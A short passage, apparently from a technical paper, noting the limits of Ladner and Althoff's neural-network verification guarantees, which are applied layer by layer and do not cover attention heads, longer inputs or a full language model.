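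Ladner and Althoff's guarantees do not cover attention heads or longer inputs. They also apply to one layer at a time, because current verification programs cannot handle a full language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a separate set of possible inputs for each layer instead of following the original set through the earlier attention layers and MLPs.
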